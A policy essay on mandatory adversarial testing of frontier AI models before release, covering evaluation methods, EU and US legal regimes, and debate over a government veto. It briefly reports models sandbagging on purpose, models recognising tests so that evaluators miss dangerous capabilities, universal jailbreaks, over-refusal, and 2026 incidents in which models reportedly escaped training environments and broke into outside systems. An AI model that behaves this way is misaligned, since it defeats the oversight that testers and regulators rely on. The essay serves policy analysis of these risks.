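# Required Adversarial Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Release, and Its Effect on What Developers Release

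## What adversarial testing before release is, and what "required" means

Adversarial testing of an AI model, or red-teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make the model do harm or to get past its protections. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) now run such tests before they release them publicly. The European Union has required this testing since August 2025, and three US states have passed related laws. The US and British governments test models by agreement with the companies.

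The tests matter for policy because their results may change what developers release. A developer that learns its model can help an amateur make a pathogen, or can break into a hospital's network, might withhold the model, delay it, release it with the dangerous ability blocked, or release it unchanged. To judge whether a legal duty to test makes the more cautious choices more likely, we first need to define the terms, since "testing" covers several activities and "required" covers rules that range widely in how strongly they bind developers.

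### From the end of training to public release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives a detailed account of when tests take place. The Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models, and its paper describes practice across the field, often with qualifiers such as "may" and "some developers". It is therefore a fair guide to when tests can take place, but weaker evidence of what any one company does for a given launch.

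When a company plans a new flagship model, screening starts before training. Research and assessment teams consider the planned size of the training run, any change of architecture and the model's place in the product line, and judge whether it could move past the current frontier. Some developers exempt models from dangerous-capability tests if their training uses fewer than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the arithmetic steps in training), unless the model specialises in something sensitive such as biological sequences. During training, automated benchmarks that take little effort to run give early warning. If scores rise well above the pattern of earlier generations, the company can bring forward more intensive tests or tighten security around the model. Unusually low scores are also worth investigating, because they can point to a broken test or a model that underperforms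 on purpose.

The more intensive tests usually come near or after the end of training, when the assessment team receives a candidate for release. The team may learn little from a benchmark run much earlier, because the model has not yet been fine-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions and do particular tasks.

The Forum describes three methods. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the company has already judged safe. It takes days and is often enough for a minor upgrade. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a skill that experts believe amateurs lack and would need to cause a catastrophe, such as practical laboratory technique. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. In a threat simulation, people, or the model alone, carry out a long part of an attack using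 harmless substitutes. Simulations come closest to the real danger, but they take so many resources that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model. These timings, from April 2025, suggest that routine testing by itself delays a release by days or weeks if it finds nothing alarming.

Developers often release a model in stages. While in-house evaluations continue, a company may give early access to red-teamers and trusted partners, or cap how many requests a user can send. Its own staff may already be using the model, and a rule that applies only to public release does not cover this internal deployment.

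A developer may also put strong safeguards on a model before knowing whether the model needs them, and finish the detailed assessment alongside a limited launch. The public then gets a more restricted model, but no test result caused the restriction, so not every safeguard can be traced back to a test.

### Capability evaluations and safeguard tests

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do with its safeguards off. The safeguards have to be off because a refusal looks the same as a failure in the scores. A model that refuses a virology question may be able to answer it, so the Frontier Model Forum includes distinguishing refusals from real limits among the conditions for a sound comparison.

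The Forum's own example is a trial with biology novices. One group attempts technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen with standard online resources. Another group attempts the same tasks with the model's help. The difference between them is the model's uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

In a hypothetical trial, 6 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it, so the uplift is 35% − 15% = 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 38, so the result is consistent with either a negligible effect or an alarming one. The trial can also overstate the risk, because organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. A null result may only mean that the trial was too small or the scenario slightly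 wrong.

So a developer can easily end up with a test result that neither shows danger nor rules it out. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

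A safeguard test measures how well the safeguards on the version the public will use stop someone from reaching a dangerous ability that the model has. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones) and checks on who holds an account. Testers typically receive a fixed list of harmful questions and look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They record how many of the questions the model answers in useful detail and how many hours of work the attack took. The worst finding is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests, because one person can publish it and many others can reuse it.

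Both kinds of test inform the decision to release a model. Weak safeguards matter little if the capability evaluation finds no dangerous ability, but if it finds one, the case for release depends on the safeguard test. A rule that mentions only "adversarial testing" doesn't specify which of these tests a developer must do, so a company could comply with a few days of jailbreak attempts on a model whose underlying abilities nobody had measured.

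Both kinds of test can be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Most frontier companies keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model, and some write down their methods and scoring rules beforehand so nobody can adjust the criteria after seeing the results. Developers also hire contractors, such as expert red-teamers or specialists in a field like virology. Government institutes test models too, mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, which the government renamed in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both work by agreement with developers. By June 2026 CAISI had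 agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Outside testers depend on the developer for access and often get less than in-house staff do. A team that can only use the public version can attack the safeguards, but it cannot properly measure what the model could do without them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise outside evaluators access to such things as a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

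### What a developer can do with a bad result

Withholding means not releasing a model, or one of its capabilities, at all. Delaying means releasing it later than the company otherwise would have. Weakening means releasing the model with a capability reduced or blocked.

A developer can weaken a model in two ways. It can reduce a dangerous ability itself, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, or it can leave the ability in place and add safeguards that restrict its use. Safeguards are easier to adjust after launch, but a jailbreak can bypass them. They fail entirely on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove them. Both approaches can also interfere with legitimate work, including through over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing legitimate requests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose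 AI Models* (2025) recognises this problem by encouraging methods that reduce biosecurity risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical capability.

Restricted access falls under more than one heading. A company may give vetted users, such as security firms or hospitals, a model with few safeguards while the public gets a more limited version or nothing. This is a release for the vetted users, but for everyone else the model has been weakened or withheld. If the company later opens the model to everyone, the restriction will have been a delay.

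Some of these responses are also easier to see than others. Users soon notice when a model refuses their requests. A delay is visible only relative to a planned date, and companies have little reason to announce one. A model that a company quietly abandons may leave no public trace, so a count of known cases will probably understate withholding more than it understates weakening.

### A ladder of obligation

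Rules that go by the name of mandatory testing can oblige a developer to do quite different things. It helps to arrange them as a ladder:

1. The developer must test its model.
2. The developer must publish information about its tests or report it to an authority.
3. Someone outside the company must test the model or audit the developer.
4. Release depends on the result.

On rung 1, a developer can find something alarming, keep the result on file and release the model anyway, unless another rule prevents it. On rung 2, other people see the results, which may change the developer's decision through embarrassment, liability or a call from a regulator. On rung 3, the choice of tester is at least partly up to someone other than the developer. Only rung 4 bars a company from releasing the model until it passes a test or an authority agrees. The rungs do not always build on each other. For example,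 a law can require a company to publish its approach to risk but leave the content of the tests almost entirely to the company.

The EU AI Act starts on rung 1. Its *Article 55* requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Providers must also mitigate the risks, so a developer that found a serious danger and did nothing would be in breach, although it doesn't need anyone's permission to launch.

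Companies that sign the code of practice reach higher rungs. Signing is optional, and a provider can show compliance in some other way, according to the EU AI Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an explanatory web page. At rung 2, signatories complete a full risk assessment and send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, before they place a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. For rung 3, the Future of Life Institute notes that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, unless the model is already proven to be comparably safe to another or the company has made reasonable efforts and cannot secure an evaluator. The value of the outside check will depend heavily on how often companies use those exceptions.

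The code comes close to rung 4 in one requirement. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add mitigations and assess the model again. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the developer decides whether its own model passes.

US state laws sit mostly on rung 2. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that under California's SB 53, frontier companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the means to verify the companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). The Illinois law imposes duties similar to California's and adds independent audits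 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*), the first of which the lawyer Jonathan Tam dates to 2028 in *United States*. These are compliance audits, which check whether a company has followed the rules that apply to it, including its own published framework, and do not require the auditor to attack the model.

A gate keeps a model inside the company until the authority approves its release, whereas a stopping power lets the company release the model unless the authority intervenes. The EU has a stopping power. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That is a serious sanction against a model that runs on a company's own servers, but it is much less effective against an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

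The same distinction applies to a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Several bills in Congress go further and would require evaluations before deployment, but Tam notes that none has become law. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that California's officials issued recommendations on 18 November 2026, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

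China comes nearest to rung 4. A company generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it can offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Those checks concentrate on unlawful and politically sensitive content rather than on help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Where each regime stood in December 2026:

| Regime | Highest rung | What it involves | Status |
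|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 by statute; 2 and 3 for signatories of the code | Adversarial testing and mitigation; for signatories, a report before release and outside evaluation, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| China | 4 in part | Security assessment and registration before a public launch, mainly about content | In force |
| California | 2 | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
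| New York | 2 | Published framework, transparency report by the time of deployment | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 2, later 3 | Similar duties, plus annual independent compliance audits | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US federal | None | Voluntary testing with CAISI | No general statute; bills pending |
| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary testing with UK AISI | No statutory duty to test |

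Most of what politicians and journalists call mandatory testing therefore goes no higher than rung 3, and two of the three state laws had not yet taken effect. The US federal row needs a qualification, because a government with no testing law can still interfere with a release by other means. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department required export licences for certain Anthropic models. An order issued the same month invites developers to submit models before release but does not require it.

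There is less evidence beyond these seven regimes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment and mitigating risk. This measure covers more than testing, so it is weak evidence about any single rung, but it suggests that enforceable gates are rare.

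The United States once had a federal rule on rung 2. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team test results with the federal government, but it did not let officials block a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The difference a mandate makes

Suppose that a company covered by the EU's rules tests a model, finds a dangerous ability and releases the model with that ability blocked. It is tempting to credit the law. But the company may well have done the same in a world without the law, and in that case the law changed nothing about this release. The effect of a mandate is a difference:

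effect = what the developer did under the mandate − what it would have done without it

Only the first term is observable, because the second is a counterfactual. There is good reason to think the counterfactual includes substantial testing of frontier models. In July 2023, before any of the rules in the table applied, seven companies promised the White House that they would conduct internal and external security testing of their products before release. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed safety frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In these frameworks, a company sets thresholds of capability or risk in advance and states what it will do if a model reaches one. Some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The EU's duty to test began later, in August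 2025, and California's law followed in January 2026.

Bengio and colleagues write that the companies that added safeguards in 2025 "chose" to do so. They count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks that year, and they describe most risk management as still voluntary. Lawmakers have often built on what companies were already doing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends the three state laws partly by arguing that mandated transparency holds developers to safety commitments. Such a law could be useful and still show almost no effect on the day it starts, at least among companies that were already keeping their commitments.

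There are several ways to estimate what developers would have released without a testing requirement, and all of them have problems. Comparing releases before and after a law took effect is difficult because models also became more capable over that period, which gave developers more reason to add safeguards anyway. Comparing developers that a law covers with those it does not is difficult because the laws apply to the largest companies and models. A model may reach Europe later than America because of privacy or competition law rather than a testing requirement. Companies give reasons for their decisions, but they have an interest in crediting their own caution for popular restrictions and blaming regulators for unpopular ones. The clearest evidence perhaps comes from the few cases in which a government acted against a named model on a known date.

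Commercial and political pressure also makes the effect of a testing requirement harder to estimate. Pressure from a large customer or a senator, or an accident at a rival, can lead a company to hold a model back even when no rule requires testing. Companies may also have adopted voluntary testing partly because they expected legislation or hoped to prevent it. If so, a comparison with existing company policy will understate the effect of the prospect of regulation, because that prospect already influenced the policy.

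It is also possible to underestimate a mandate's effect over time. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when a competitor pulls ahead, so a mandate that adds nothing this year might prevent the company from weakening its testing the next. The effect is also likely to be small for a developer with a well-staffed assessment team and much larger for one that would otherwise have skipped the tests. The most informative comparison would therefore follow developers that had no testing policy of their own until a rule applied to them, but few of those seem to be left among the leading Western companies.

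## The case for a binding test before release

Supporters of a binding test object that testing is voluntary, even if the leading companies do it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes most labs as responsible and cooperative. But they submit models to CAISI by choice and can stop whenever they like, and he thinks the public would never accept this in other industries with comparable dangers. He wants Congress to require a review of the most advanced models and keep any that fail off the market.

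### Why supporters want an authority that can refuse

The argument starts with who would bear the harm. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen or shut down a hospital's network, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer or agreed to the risk. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes an industry with concentrated rewards and widely spread risks.

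An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion, provide another $3 billion in value to users, and carry a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The developer has $50 billion in assets, the most a court could collect from it.

expected harm to everyone = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

expected loss to the developer = 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

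The release does twice as much expected harm as good, yet the developer comes out $1.5 billion ahead. Holding the developer liable afterward narrows this gap but can't close it when the damage exceeds what the company owns. This calculation leaves out the developer's reputation and its staff's consciences, so it shows only that a developer can have a financial incentive to release a model that does more harm than good.

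Competition strengthens the incentive to skimp on testing. A company that spends extra weeks on tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone tested thoroughly. *Certified Safe* lists skimping on safety under competition among the industry features that make large-scale harm more likely. A rule that binds every frontier developer removes the competitive disadvantage of testing carefully.

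Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, made a related point in June 2026, on the day President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) cites the episode as an example of good actors working with the government to protect vulnerable organisations, but adds that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". The episode also counts against a mandate, because it shows that a company can resist the pressure to rush. Supporters therefore base their case on the risk that another developer, or the same one in a tighter race, would not.

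A model can also be difficult to recall after release. *Certified Safe* recounts how US drug inspectors had to track down crates of a poisonous medicine across the country in 1937, and more than 100 people died before they had retrieved it all. Nobody can retrieve an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. This argument is weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off, although that does not remove attackers from a network they have already entered or erase instructions they have already saved.

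Supporters conclude from these premises that an authority must be able to block a model before its release. They add that the government knows things a developer doesn't. Sexton wants reviewers to consult the intelligence agencies, whose classified information might change the decision about whether a model is safe to release.

The premises establish that somebody outside the company should be able to stop a dangerous release, but they don't quite establish that a binding test is needed. For a hosted model, a power like the European Commission's to stop a release might be enough, if the authority learned of the danger quickly and was willing to act. A binding test has a clearer advantage when the release is irreversible, or when officials would otherwise learn of the danger only after it had caused damage.

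Political support for mandatory rules grew after the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), Gottheimer cited those break-ins as proof that "clear, mandatory rules of the road" are needed. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations.

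However, those incidents are weak evidence for a test before public release. By Gottheimer's account, the models had escaped from their training environments, so such a test would have come too late. The coalition seems to have recognized this, since it asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

### Two designs for a gate

Sexton sets five criteria for a credible regime. It should be *mandatory* for any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, with the frontier defined by training volume and capability. It should be *holistic*, with an overall, independent evaluation of whether the model is safe to release. It should be *iterative*, with oversight continuing during development and after launch. It should be *transparent*, so that the public can follow the reasoning behind reviews as far as is practical. It should also be *pro-competitive*,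 so that the burden does not make responsible developers give up on the frontier.

According to the body of the memo, trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and any decision to block a model would be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. So the regime would often delay or restrict access, with permanent withholding as the extreme case.

Some of these aims conflict. Reviewers who rely on classified information cannot fully explain a refusal to the public, or perhaps even to the developer. The memo also sets no pass mark, so a strict agency and a lenient one could both claim to meet all five criteria. It says that reviewers should decide whether a model is safe to release, but not how much uplift to a novice bioweapon-maker would make a model fail, or how many hours a model must resist jailbreaks to pass.

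Sexton is open to two answers on who should decide whether a model is released. CAISI could do it, which would be simple and would give the gatekeeper easier access to classified material, but would also put release authority in the executive branch, where a White House could misuse it. Or the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. They might be better insulated from politics, but the labs would pay them, and Sexton warns that badly designed auditors could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

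He argues that a gate would not give the government a new veto because the government already has one, as it showed in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. In his view, the choice is between improvised vetoes and predictable ones. This is probably his most persuasive point for readers who distrust regulators, but it assumes that a statute would replace the improvised powers. A new law could just as easily leave those powers in place and add another requirement.

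*Certified Safe* proposes approval regulation, under which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer. If the experiments are inconclusive, as small uplift trials often are, the developer cannot release the model.

The proposal borrows its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would apply for permission to train. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would grow, and agree to security measures that the regulator could verify. During monitored training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that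 the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the developer would receive a document setting out the conditions for deployment and the safety measures it had to maintain afterwards.

Agreeing the requirements before the results are in makes it harder for either side to change the standard to suit the outcome. However, the scheme depends on someone being able to write those requirements. *Certified Safe* lists the difficulty of specifying a complete set, and of creating reliable experiments for each requirement, among the main challenges. It also notes that some firms might evade the gate by deploying models without approval, for example inside the company, and that a computing threshold might catch harmless models. It recommends that agencies and researchers improve evaluation techniques well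 before any such law takes effect.

The analogy with other licensed products has also appealed to people in the Trump administration. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, has compared testing AI models before release to approving drugs. But the president's order of 2 June expressly ruled out treating its voluntary framework as a licensing or preclearance requirement.

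### The American AI Security Act

The most concrete recent design is a bill that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules for covered models with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial modification, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

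The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is narrower than Sexton's overall judgment of safety. The agency would have 30 days and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer would generally have to implement any recommendations before deployment. If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could deploy the model.

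A developer that submitted a model on 1 March would expect an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April with the extension. The review would delay the launch by less than that if the company still had other work to finish before release. If its own final tests took three weeks and ran alongside the NSA's, a 30-day review would add nine days and a 60-day review would add 39.

The bill reaches rung 4, but with a time limit: if the government does not respond within 60 days, the developer can go ahead. Under *Certified Safe*, a model cannot proceed without approval. The limit protects developers from an agency that delays applications. It also means that an overstretched agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time, and the most worrying models are likely to need the longest tests. The Frontier Model Forum's account of current practice suggests that 60 days is enough for a bottleneck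 assessment, which takes a couple of weeks, but an alarming result could require a threat simulation as well.

Gottheimer presents the bill as compatible with fast development. "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," he said when he announced it in September, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Whether development stays fast would depend largely on regulations the Commerce Department has yet to write, especially the definition of a covered model. A broad definition of "substantial modification" could cover many of the updates companies ship between flagship releases.

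Congress has seen similar proposals. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created a federal safety review office and prohibited deploying risky models, according to its 2024 entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. That bill is now defunct. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have barred anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with its disclosure duties and fined violators at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki.

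### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

In September, Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) gives the terms, which Reuters obtained from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

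The negotiators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that they were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. It is therefore unclear whether the draft would require models to pass a test before release or only let officials block a release.

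Another group of senators had asked for a statute in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Senator Schiff's office published, they argued that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build American models while letting the government act quickly on genuine risks. That argument supports predictable rules set by Congress, but not necessarily a binding test before release.

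In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, which takes an intermediate position. Sexton explains that an independent auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. He objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower still, because only a judge could halt a model.

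Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections and will control them from January 2027. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report that named no specific bill. One may be Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which would set up a testing and verification process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another may come from Senator John Hickenlooper, who told reporters that his priorities include robust third-party evaluation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Independent testing alone would put these proposals on rung 3.

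*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. The reported changes concern incident reports, state laws and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None would require developers to obtain approval before release.

Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, so Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs. Passing it would still be difficult in the next Congress, where Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, four short of the 60 votes that usually end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and a two-thirds majority in the House, where the Democrats hold at least 259 seats. Trump has called demands for AI regulation a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes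 AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, and a binding test probably needs that kind of Republican support to become law before 2029.

### What supporters expect to happen

If supporters are right, a binding test will mainly affect the few models that give real help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers will more often withhold these models or delay them until their safeguards hold. Other models will pass review and reach users at about the same time as they would have without the test. The effect should be largest for the developer that would otherwise have tested least.

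The case for a binding test would be weaker if reviews delayed harmless models as long as dangerous ones, or if developers released the same products, on the same dates and with the same safeguards, as they would have without the test. Refusals alone are a poor measure of the test's effect, because a developer that expects a strict review will fix its model before submitting it. An agency that never refused a release might be highly effective or useless, and outsiders would need to see how models changed before and during review to tell which.

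The prediction also rests on the assumption that the government can quickly distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton himself considers too small for systematic assessment. He also concedes that frontier models appear every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

He replies that Congress should pay for the capacity CAISI needs, with at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its present budget. He notes that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has called for the same sum. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But authorisation only permits spending,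 and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The money would also have had to cover voluntary standards and monitoring as well as evaluations.

Supporters can add that the workload would be modest. *Certified Safe* points out that few companies can afford to train a model that reaches dangerous capabilities, so a regulator would have few developers to examine. Gottheimer's bill uses the NSA, which already has staff with security clearances. He told an audience in November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. The NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, though, so it would presumably need to borrow biologists and chemists.

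More money and borrowed staff would take time to arrive, and until then some cases would be decided by default when the deadline in Gottheimer's bill passed. Congress has faced this problem with medicines. In 1938 it gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, the same maximum the NSA would have under the bill, and in 1962 it extended the period to 180 days.

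## The case against giving government a veto over releases

Opponents of a release veto can read the history of drug approval as a warning. In 1962, Congress extended the deadline for reviewing new drugs, and it also began requiring companies to wait for approval and to prove that their medicines work as well as that they are safe. A veto over AI models might also begin with a short deadline and a narrow purpose, and lawmakers might later remove both limits.

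Most of these opponents favour testing but object to letting officials decide what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law from June 2026, takes this position. Under it, Congress would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation of their abilities and safeguards before public release. CAISI would recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response. Khan's (2026) line-by-line commentary of the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, focuses on the limit that separates this plan from a binding gate, which is that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

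OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government's part in the rollout of GPT-5.6. The company also wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing improvements in small steps. If every step needed approval, a developer would have reason to save up its changes for one large release, and users would get many new abilities at once.

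### Rivals, defenders and favoured customers

A review delays only the developers who submit to it. If an American company leads a foreign rival by 180 days and has to wait 60 days for permission to release, its lead in the market shrinks by a third. The problem is worse if the rival publishes open-weight models. People who want a dangerous capability can then download it from abroad while the American version, whose developer could have watched for misuse, is still under review. Concern about rivals also shapes the more moderate proposals. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promises protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

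Supporters of a veto can answer that a company keeps working during a review, so its research lead need not shrink. Releasing a model can also help rivals catch up through distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) asks developers to monitor for such attacks. A law covering every model offered in the United States would also bind foreign companies' hosted services, though not files downloaded from abroad. The argument about rivals is therefore persuasive mainly when an open-weight model of similar ability is close behind. If the nearest one is a year away, holding back the American model keeps the ability from most attackers for as long as the hold lasts.

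Delaying a release also keeps the model from people who would use it for protection. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to the hospital as to a criminal. If criminals already have other tools, the hospital may lose more from the delay than the criminals do. This argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a company can often repair a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

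Sexton would give the model first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. That would help a large bank or power company more than it would help a small clinic or the volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of companies depend on.

Early access for some also means somebody has to choose who gets it. If officials choose, they decide which companies get a powerful tool before their competitors. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model's use by particular people or categories of people. Supporters would call this less harsh than a total ban, since defenders could keep the model while others lost it. They can also point out that developers already choose their early customers for commercial reasons. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce favouritism, but they would slow the selection when speed matters most to defenders.

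### How officials might misuse the power

A government that can stop a release can use the power against a company it dislikes. Opponents of a veto can cite a recent use of a related power. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that the label was causing immediate and irreparable harm, as business partners reconsidered their contracts and federal agencies removed its Claude models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A federal court in Northern California granted the company a preliminary victory on 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The judge paused the designation.

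The case shows an administration using a security power against a developer during a dispute with it, but it is limited evidence. The injunction was preliminary, a parallel case was continuing in Washington, and the designation was not a safety review. A release veto would be harder to challenge in public, because officials would not have to refuse anything. They could ask for one more test, or let a company know that its review would go more smoothly if it were more helpful elsewhere.

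Discretion can also work in a company's favour. Khan warns that an agency free to keep updating its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. She wants binding requirements to go through the usual American procedure for regulations, with public comment and a stated reason for each change.

Supporters of a veto can repeat Sexton's point that officials already have improvised vetoes. A statute could at least require officials to give written reasons and treat developers equally, if it also took away the older powers.

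### The constitutional argument

In the United States, a veto also has to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an official order that forbids speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown strong enough grounds.

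To apply this doctrine to AI, opponents must show that releasing a model is a form of speech. They have some support from *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel ruled that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his program. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling never became settled law. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order was lawful because it targeted what the program did, regardless of any idea it expressed.

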